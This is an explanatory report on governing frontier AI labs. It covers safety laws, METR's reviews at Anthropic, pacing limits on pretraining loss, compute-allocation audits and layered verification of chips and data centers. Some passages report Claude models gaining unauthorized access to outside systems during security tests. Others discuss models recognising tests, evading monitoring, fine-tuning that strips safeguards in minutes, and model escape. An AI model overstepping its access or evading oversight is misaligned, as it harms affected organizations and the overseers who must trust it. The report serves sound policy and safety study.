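A cloud provider can count the chips a lab rents, but it cannot tell what the lab's models will be able to do. Only the lab has the test results, customer accounts, master copy of the weights and records of how its staff use a model before release. To influence any of these, a government has to regulate the lab or win its cooperation.

### What only a lab can control

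Nobody can work out what a model can do from a count of chips or operations, so labs run tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes one kind of test for biological weapons, which works roughly like this:

1. The testers give novices a simulated version of the core steps of an attack.
2. Some of the novices may use the model and the others may not.
3. The testers compare how often each group succeeds. The difference, often called uplift, is the model's contribution.
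4. The lab compares the result with a limit in its safety framework, a published plan for handling dangerous capabilities. If the model is over the limit, the lab has to add safeguards.

Suppose 5% of the unaided novices complete the steps and 20% of the aided ones do. The model has quadrupled the success rate, but someone still has to judge whether that risk is intolerable. The result is also closer to a minimum than a maximum, because an attacker with better tools or more patience might get more out of the same model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they behave differently when they do, the evidence is weaker still.

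A lab that hosts its own model decides who may use it. The lab can sell access only to approved organizations, filter the model's answers, close accounts, and change any of this overnight. It also decides which employees can copy the weights.

Internal use is the hardest stage for outsiders to observe, since a lab can use a model on its own code and experiments months before releasing it. Harm can also occur at this stage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of the models was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so a rule that applied only from the day of release would not have covered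 that case.

### Duties in Europe, California and New York

Three laws set safety duties for frontier developers, though New York's does not take effect until January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Test the most capable models and reduce their risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
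| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Penalties possible from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

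The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

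The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and ultimately order the provider to withdraw the model from the European market. It has had these powers only since August 2026, so it has little enforcement record to judge.

California's law relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessment and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risk from its internal use of models, which no chip or cloud rule covers. The law also protects employees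 who report dangers.

A developer breaks California's SB 53 if it ignores its own framework or misleads the public about the risks. The state does not rule on whether the framework is good enough, so the easiest way for a company to avoid disputes over compliance is to write a looser one. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the wording, which it had written itself, was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

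California's fines are also small for companies of this size. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in about an hour, while the EU could fine it up to $300 million. Publicity is probably the stronger deterrent in California.

Congress has not passed a law setting safety duties for frontier developers. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Otherwise, the federal government has relied on promises from developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, points to the White House Accords, under which labs agreed to establish safety standards and best practices (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

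A federal law would not necessarily add to the labs' duties. Anthropic's draft variation on a proposal called the Frontier Act leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft not clearly better than passing no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

All three laws start with a threshold for training compute, and many of the best models of 2026 fell below the American one. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had already proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would apply the duties to large AI developers as companies, for example those that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research and development. They argue that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability, and that many of the risks come from the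 developer's activities as a whole. Poor security and careless internal use of AI agents, for instance, are faults of the company rather than of any one model.

A developer could not avoid a spending threshold by splitting a training run or moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and accountants already check most of the figures the threshold would use. California and New York partly take this approach. Their heaviest duties fall on developers that have revenue above $500 million and have trained a model above the compute threshold. Dropping the compute condition would extend those duties to high-revenue developers whose models fall below that threshold, without requiring new measurements.

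A revenue test would miss a well-funded lab with nothing yet to sell, while a spending test would cover it but require the regulator to decide how much of Google's spending on search or advertising counts as AI research. Neither test would cover a small company that cheaply modified a dangerous model, so a company-based trigger suits rules about the leading developers better than rules about a particular danger.

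### What METR could check at Anthropic

Most of these duties require a lab to describe itself accurately, so their value depends on whether outsiders can check the description. The best evidence on this comes from three rounds of work at Anthropic in 2026.

In May, METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how much AI helped them. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, among other things, and thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk.

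In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, was low. It claimed mainly that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment it knew about. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the report's internal version. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence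 suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not ask to try the unreleased models and Anthropic did not offer.

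METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought 1.3 times or 3 times was also plausible. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR based its estimate of the speed-up partly on Anthropic's combined index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

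The public cannot check the rest of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered but not what it removed. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

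The redactions covered a question on which Anthropic's public and private statements differed. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its work considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the confidential text gave a central estimate just under twofold and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

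Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and it makes verification harder at this layer than at the others. An inspector who counts chips in a data center learns little that would help a competitor, whereas evidence of how fast a lab is improving may also reveal its methods. In November, the chairman of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. A regulator with a legal right to the documents and a duty to keep them secret could avoid this problem. METR has no such right, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

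Outside review still helped in ways that don't depend on publication. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for signs that its models had reached the open internet, and found three incidents. Only while gathering material for METR did it discover that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

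Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. More access does not help much without an agreed quantity to check. The pacing proposals of late 2026, which aim to slow the leading labs together, try to supply one.

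### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes the measure that labs themselves use to track pretraining. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Pretraining loss is the model's average surprise at each next token of a text:

Loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 40% has a loss of 0.92, and at 50% the loss is 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the loss.

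Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, labs would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One suggested milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out.

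Loss reflects improvements in algorithms that a count of operations does not. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Reducing loss from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the first rate and sixteen months at the second. But the test text is a small sample from OpenAI's own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly due to how OpenAI measured loss.

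Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve in reply and raised three objections, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out:

1. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which is how o3 outperformed GPT-4.5 despite a worse loss.
2. A lab can change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as good, at almost no cost.
3. A limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

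The second objection is that a very capable model can have a high loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite because it gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero. Auditors would notice a trick that crude, since they could read the training code and data or briefly retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. But a lab might also change its training objective for good reasons, and then it would be hard to tell whether the lab was cheating.

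Even if all labs are honest, their losses are hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 900. If one lab splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other splits it into 1,300, its loss per token is 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. Measuring the loss per character of a shared text would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could produce such a text fairly easily.

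A harder problem to fix is that, during the pause, a lab that has reached the limit can keep improving its algorithms without using them in a large run. Larsen and colleagues warn that rivals could steal this unused progress, or that a lab could use it all at once when the limit rose. They would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms as well. They still favor Pachocki's proposal as it stands, because a flawed standard gives the labs something to amend, but they note that the proposal does not specify who would judge compliance.

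Kaplan would track three things besides loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are more closely tied to the danger than loss is, but harder to measure. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying the research speedup and estimated it at a factor of 1.3 to 3.

### Auditing how a lab divides its compute

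Larsen and Dean would limit the share of a lab's compute that goes to making models more capable, which leaves the lab free to serve customers. In one of their examples, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and customers get 51%. The audit has four steps:

1. The lab logs every job, with the chips and hours it used, who started it and what code or data it ran.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, using AI for most of the sorting and people for some of it.
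3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen jobs that it counted as something other than capabilities work.
4. An independent auditor checks the result.

The random sample is a powerful check that takes little effort. If a tenth of the compute in the "other" category were really capabilities work, 30 projects drawn in proportion to their compute would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise it from the description.

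Larsen and Dean concede that this basic version would not withstand a lab determined to cheat. They worry most that a lab could use outside compute that never enters the log, or mislabel capabilities work. They claim that with additional measures an audit could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure, but nobody has yet tried this design on an uncooperative lab.

If the 6% refers to a lab's total compute, a lab with a 15% cap could be using 21%. That is 40% more than allowed, but less than a third of the 66% it might use without a cap, so the policy would still slow it down considerably. The policy would not rule out a secret training run, however, because 6% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 was about 71,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about eight weeks.

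Defining capabilities work may cause more trouble than the arithmetic. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to get round it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss research that advances capabilities. They also ignore anything that takes little compute, which keeps the audit manageable, but an idea can take little compute to find and still reduce the compute needed for every later run.

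Labs also need a reason to report truthfully. Larsen and Dean would first make the disclosure part of a lab's framework under SB 53, whose $1 million penalty is a weak deterrent, and then move it into financial disclosures, where false statements carry real liability. That second step is becoming possible, since Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Anthropic has published its own figures on compute allocation, but it dropped the outside check of that allocation in METR's assessment.

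### Moving away, staying abroad and copying

A lab cannot escape these laws by moving its headquarters. The EU's rules apply to any model on the European market, and California's still apply to a company that leaves the state but does business there. Duties on internal use are easier to escape, because they concern models that may never reach a customer. A lab that developed models elsewhere and sold only finished products in Europe and California could argue that these laws do not cover its unreleased models. Moving would be slow and expensive for labs with thousands of staff and long contracts for American data centers, but a new lab could start somewhere else.

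Foreign labs are a bigger gap in coverage, because no American pacing agreement would bind China's labs. If only American labs paused, Chinese labs could narrow the American lead during the pause, and might gain further from any leaked research.

Other developers can also learn from the leading labs' products through distillation, which means sending a rival's model large numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so its activity could pass for that of an ordinary busy customer.

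Training on that many answers takes very little compute. If each exchange were 2,000 tokens long, a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would need about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train on all of them once, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The EU counts the original model's compute towards the copy's total, but a regulator can apply this rule only if it knows that the copying took place. The lab whose model is being copied has the best chance of detecting it, by checking customers' identities and looking for coordinated questions across accounts. The lab also has a commercial reason to try, so distillation is one of the few risks where labs' and regulators' interests mostly align.

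### Why control ends when weights are published

A lab that hosts a model can correct mistakes. If someone finds a way to get bomb-making advice from the model, the lab can patch it, ban the user or shut down the service. Once the lab publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy on their own machines, and none of these actions affects that copy. The EU can order a provider to withdraw a model, and the provider can delete the download page, but copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

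Safety training can also be removed once a model's weights are published. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only by using more than a third of the compute that went into the original, far more than this kind of fine-tuning needs. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is more than 4,000 times what one H100 could do in a month.

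Gomes opposes restricting open weights for two main reasons. The first is that closed models have the same weakness, since the ten-example attack also worked on an OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune over the internet. That is true, but OpenAI, unlike a publisher of open weights, can inspect the training examples, withdraw the modified model and close the account.

The stronger reason is that, for much of the world, a downloaded model is the main route to AI that does not depend on a foreign company. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. If governments block downloads without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to move to informal channels and unsupervised foreign providers. The proposed remedy is to build safeguards into the chips, so that people can share weights freely while the hardware checks how the weights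 are used. Even if that worked, it would take many years, because the chips already in use have no such safeguards.

Some duties still work for a developer that publishes its weights, because they apply before publication or to the company itself. Regulators can require it to test the model for safety and document it, and can fine it for lying. The EU exempts open models from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The safety test has to be stricter for a published model, because the developer must test it with the safeguards removed and allow for better tools that other people may build around it later. A lab that keeps its weights can test a model with its safeguards on and test it again next year.

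## How controls at different layers reinforce or replace one another

Governments rarely rely on one layer. The United States restricts chipmaking machines, chips and rented computing power, while California regulates the labs that use them. Two controls are complements if one makes the other work better, and substitutes if one can do the other's job. Chip sales records complement data center inspections, because inspectors who know how many chips a company bought can tell when some are missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reliable checks on how foreign buyers use their chips could substitute for some country-wide export bans and let American companies sell more.

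Whether two controls are substitutes or complements matters most when one of them fails. A government that loses a substitute can still use the other control, but losing a complement also weakens the one that remains.

### When three checks are worth only one

Suppose a company that wants to train a forbidden model has to get past a chip seller, a cloud provider and an auditor at its own lab. Its chances of fooling them, in invented numbers, are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If the checks are independent, it fools all three 6% of the time:

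0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

Now suppose all three checks rely on the same fact, such as who owns the company. A false ownership declaration that fools the seller may then fool the cloud provider and the auditor too. In the worst case, every company that gets past the seller also gets past the other two, and 30% succeed, the same share as if the seller's check were the only one.

The American rule of November 2026 is close to this worst case. According to Morrison Foerster, its controls on chip exports to five countries, on remote access and on foreign fabs all depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Chinese group that convincingly posed as American could use the same false papers to buy chips, rent them and order new ones from a fab. Checks based on other evidence, such as chip serial numbers or bank records, would be harder to evade with a single set of false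 papers.

Multiplying the chances also works only for checks that a violator has to pass one after another. Baker and colleagues divide the job of verifying rules on large-scale AI into four tasks:

1. Confirm that developers did the work they declared.
2. Confirm that the declared work followed the rules.
3. Confirm that known data centers did no other large-scale work.
4. Confirm that there are no hidden data centers.

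A violator needs only one way to escape detection and will pick the easiest. If three good checks leave a 6% chance of hiding a data center, but a single check leaves a 40% chance of hiding a job in a known data center, the violator will use the known one. A fourth check on hidden sites would not change the 40%. Baker and colleagues add that a violator could spread a violation over several tasks, keeping each small enough to escape notice. They suggest setting the limit for each task at perhaps half the overall limit.

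### Reconciling chips, data centers and declared work

Accountants find fraud by comparing records that different people keep, and a regulator can do the same with records from chipmakers, cloud providers and labs. The figures below are invented, for a country where every accelerator is an H100 and an inspection that covers 90 days.

| Quantity | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 200,000 | Chip sellers |
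| Chips scrapped | 8,000 | Owners, with proof |
| Chips that should exist | 192,000 | Calculation |
| Chips found | 180,000 | Inspectors |
| **Missing chips** | **12,000** | Calculation |
| Chip-hours available (180,000 × 2,160) | 389 million | Calculation |
| Chip-hours declared | 300 million | Labs and other customers |
| Chip-hours idle | 70 million | Power meters |
| **Unexplained chip-hours** | **19 million** | Calculation |

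At 30% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The unexplained chip-hours would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The missing chips could perform another 2.8 × 10²⁵ if they ran the whole time. The total is enough to train two models the size of GPT-4.

No single layer's records would have revealed both gaps. Without the sales records, inspectors who counted 180,000 chips would have had no reason to think any were missing. The labs' declarations look complete until someone compares them with how much computing the data centers could have done. Comparing the layers' records also helps locate the fault, since missing chips point to an owner or reseller, and unexplained hours point to an operator or its tenants.

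Neither gap proves a violation. A 5% error in the total would be 19 million chip-hours, as much as the unexplained figure. Idle time is the least reliable entry, because an operator has an incentive to overstate it. Sensors inside the building can help detect hidden work, which makes declared jobs look too slow or chips use more power than those jobs need. Baker and colleagues would respond to an ambiguous result in stages, starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or a partial penalty.

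The limit being enforced determines how accurate the comparison has to be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size takes about 935,000 chip-hours, or 0.24% of the total in the example, which is too small a share to find by subtracting one rough total from another. Baker and colleagues accept that outside measurements suit only rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

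Inspectors can get more precision by testing the declared work itself. The developer hands over saved stages of a training run, and inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen segments on their own chips to see whether they get roughly the same results. This needs a data center that both sides trust not to leak the developer's secrets. A developer might also fake a training record that passes the test, so Baker and colleagues want further checks on the data and code.

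### Inspectors, cameras and staff

Access to buildings and people can often replace technology that is not ready. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to keep track of chips, either of which could substitute for the other. Chips could report their own location, which needs better security than today's chips have. Or inspectors could count the chips in each data center and install cameras to check that none are removed, which a government could start immediately. Location reporting is easier for a country with secret sites to accept, because it can reveal a chip's general location without letting inspectors in.

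One proposal would spare regulators from having to tell training from inference. A regulator would let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the world. Text from a running model would get through easily, but the much larger updates that clusters exchange during training would not. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the customer's code. Methods for training over slow connections undermine this idea. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training needed a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

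Employees who could report cheating complement nearly every technical check, because defeating a check usually takes several people. A hardware engineer told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design requires several levels of approval, so many people at the manufacturer would normally know about it. A state might hide a data center from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies have ever built an underwater data center, and each has staff who could reveal the project.

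### How one control moves demand to the next

Blocking one route to computing power often sends buyers to another. The ban on chip sales to China gave Chinese companies a reason to rent the same chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its November 2026 rule to stop those rentals.

The rule should in turn push Chinese training somewhere else, though it is too new for anyone to have measured the effect. A Chinese lab that loses its data center in Malaysia could rent one in the United States, which the rule doesn't cover. It could also train in China on Huawei's chips or smuggled ones. How much it can do there depends on controls further up the supply chain. If Huawei runs short of high-bandwidth memory, as estimates of its stockpile suggest it could, few chips will be available to replace the rented ones. The memory and equipment controls therefore reinforce the remote-access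 rule. Smuggling weakens the rule, and the rule probably makes smuggling more profitable, because labs that cannot rent chips will pay more to buy them.

Training that moves to China also becomes harder to observe. American officials can question the operator of a data center in Malaysia and threaten to cut off its supply of future chips, but they can do neither with the operator of a cluster of smuggled chips in China. This may be acceptable if the aim is to slow China down, but it makes a later treaty harder to verify. Barnett, who cares most about such a treaty, recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and giving them cloud access instead, which would keep the chips in a few large data centers that inspectors can find.

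### When controls work against each other

A control at one layer can also shorten the time a control at another stays effective. A ban on chip sales works until the target country can make enough good chips itself. Stricter limits on selling it chipmaking equipment reduce its chip output now but give its own toolmakers more customers, so the chip ban may stop working sooner.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chip ban deprives a rival of 80% of the computing power it would otherwise have, and that the rival's own industry catches up after eight years. The total loss is 8 × 0.8, or 6.4 years' worth of computing power. If a stricter equipment control raises the loss to 90% but leads the industry to catch up after six years, the total is 6 × 0.9, or 5.4. The rival loses less overall under the stricter control, although for those six years it has only half the computing power it would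 have had under the milder one. The stricter control produces a larger total loss only if it speeds up the rival's industry by less than about eleven months.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very loose ones let evasion continue. The best results came from calibrated enforcement that regulated companies could afford to comply with. The model shows that controls could backfire this way, but not that they have in China. Nobody knows the real size of any such effect there, and the evidence on Chinese toolmakers differs by type of machine.

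Security measures at a lab can also interfere with inspection at a data center. One proposal would attach devices that record some of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Encrypting that traffic protects the lab's model from thieves, but inspectors can't use the recordings unless the lab shares the key, and sharing it creates another place from which the key could be stolen.

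### When one company occupies several layers

Vertical integration, the ownership of several layers by one company, reduces the number of firms to regulate. Google, for example, designs accelerators, runs a cloud business and owns Google DeepMind, so a regulator could learn about all three layers by inspecting one company under one legal order. It would not have to ask a cloud provider to investigate a customer, a request that raises objections about confidentiality.

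Having one company make the chips, run the cloud and train the models also removes independent records. When a lab rents Nvidia chips from a separate cloud company, the chip seller, the cloud and the lab each keep their own records, and a training run has to be consistent with all three to stay hidden. At Google, the same company could report the number of chips, the hours they ran and the compute used for each model. Its management could falsify all three records, much as one false ownership declaration could defeat three checks. The 6% in the earlier example would then move towards 30%.

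Outside chip designers' sales records cover only about a fifth of Google's computing power, because most of it comes from Google's own TPUs. But Broadcom supplies those TPUs and TSMC makes them, and either company could tell a regulator how many it delivered. Even an integrated company would therefore find it hard to fake its chip count, though it could much more easily fake records of what the chips did.

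Other companies have integrated in different ways, with different consequences for a regulator:

- Amazon designs Trainium chips and rents computing power to Anthropic, which is a separate company. The lab's records can still be compared with the cloud's, but Amazon profits from the lab's success.
- SpaceXAI and Meta run their own data centers but buy many of their chips from others, so the sellers can confirm how many they have.
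- SpaceXAI also rents a site to Anthropic, its competitor. A rival has less reason than an investor to cover up a tenant's undeclared run, though it would not want to lose the rent.
- Google has begun to sell TPUs to outside customers, which creates records of sale that did not exist while it kept them all.

The best remaining witnesses may be employees. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in developers' papers on well-known models and found 1,254 for Google's Gemini, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 287 for GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff). Companies define contributors differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but it would be hard to keep hundreds of people quiet. This safeguard will weaken if AI systems take over the work, because a company could then run a secret project with a few trusted managers.

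Baker and colleagues plan for a more extreme case, in which a government directs its country's chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and labs to work together to deceive foreign inspectors. The inspectors then cannot trust any of these companies' records, and have to bring their own measuring devices or watch the chips from the factory onward.

### Four designs that combine layers

Several researchers have worked out how controls at different layers could fit together to verify limits on AI, mostly between rival states.

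| Design | Relies most on | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, tracked from the fab into monitored data centers | Better algorithms, hidden chips and secret research |
| Baker and colleagues | Data centers and the people who work in them | Insecure chips, small clusters and automated staff |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Cloud companies at home, and a few chipmakers for treaties | Chipmaking that spreads before the new hardware is ready |
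| Barnett | A concentrated chip supply chain | A dangerous model that already exists |

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the strictest rules. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored data center. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would have stopped it too.

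The hardware limit and the training limits do not match exactly. At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s would pass 10²² FLOP in under four weeks, so a small unmonitored cluster could break the approval rule unnoticed. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take the same cluster nearly seven years. But Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so after four years 16 chips could do what takes about 1,300 today.

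The proposal would also restrict research into more capable general-purpose AI. The research ban and the chip limit complement each other, because developers facing only an effective limit on compute could still improve their models through better algorithms, and those facing only a research ban could use more chips. Inspectors would check compliance with the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which is feasible only because perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The proposal's supporters acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with exchanges of information.

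Baker and colleagues ask for less, since their scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. It has six largely separate methods, and in principle each could verify compliance without the others:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
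- national intelligence work

This design does the most to keep its layers independent, so someone who cracked the chips' security would still face the sensors and the staff. However, its technical methods do not yet work well enough. Researchers discovered 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's comparable security features in 2024 alone, and flaws in the chip itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Until the technical methods improve, the scheme depends mostly on people, and its success on how many of them a violator needs and how loyal they are.

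*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari's taxonomy of twenty mechanisms, finds that most of those a government needs at home are in use or close to it, because cloud companies already keep billing records and close accounts. The mechanisms that would do most for a treaty are largely unbuilt, including tamper-resistant counters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. The exception is physical inspection, which is available and useful for treaties, but inspectors cannot be everywhere all the time.

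According to the taxonomy, new hardware would take between eighteen months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. Work started in January 2027 would finish between the middle of 2032 and the beginning of 2035. Governments can make chip designers include the hardware only while a few firms control chipmaking, and in Ansari's scenarios that period ends between about 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, but the period would end sooner if stricter equipment controls sped up China's chip industry. Attaching a separate guard processor to chips already in use would partly avoid the delay. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be designed and tested in under two years.

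In a later paper, Ansari concludes that controls on running a model can, under certain conditions, give coverage comparable to controls on hardware. Controls on running a model suit cases where a commercial company cooperates. Even if a customer retrains the model, the hosting company's controls, such as identity checks, can survive. But these controls fail against a state that runs its own copy, so they cannot replace hardware controls in that case.

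Barnett starts from the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose and asks what would make it impossible. The paper rates fifteen ways of losing control by how hard they would be to undo. Arranged by where each loss occurs, the ratings look like this:

| Where | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs and chips | – | Losing track of chips already sold; losing track of new production | – |
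| Data centers | Subversion of chip monitoring | Training spread over many small sites | – |
| Labs and research | – | Failure of limits on research | Better algorithms; new methods and heavier inference; a dangerous model's development, release or escape |
| Politics | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | – |

Every loss in the last column occurs at the labs, though most of the regime's controls act on chips. That makes sense because a government can still count chips after a mistake, but it cannot make people forget an algorithm or prove that nobody kept a copy of a model. The chip controls are meant to prevent those losses and do little after they occur.

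Barnett also marks which losses make others more likely or more harmful. If states lose track of chips, cheaper training and training spread over many sites both become more dangerous, because more unmonitored hardware is available for them. If limits on research fail, better algorithms follow directly. Subverted monitoring is easier to recover from because a crude substitute exists. States could switch their AI chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it, but they would lose everything useful that the chips were doing.

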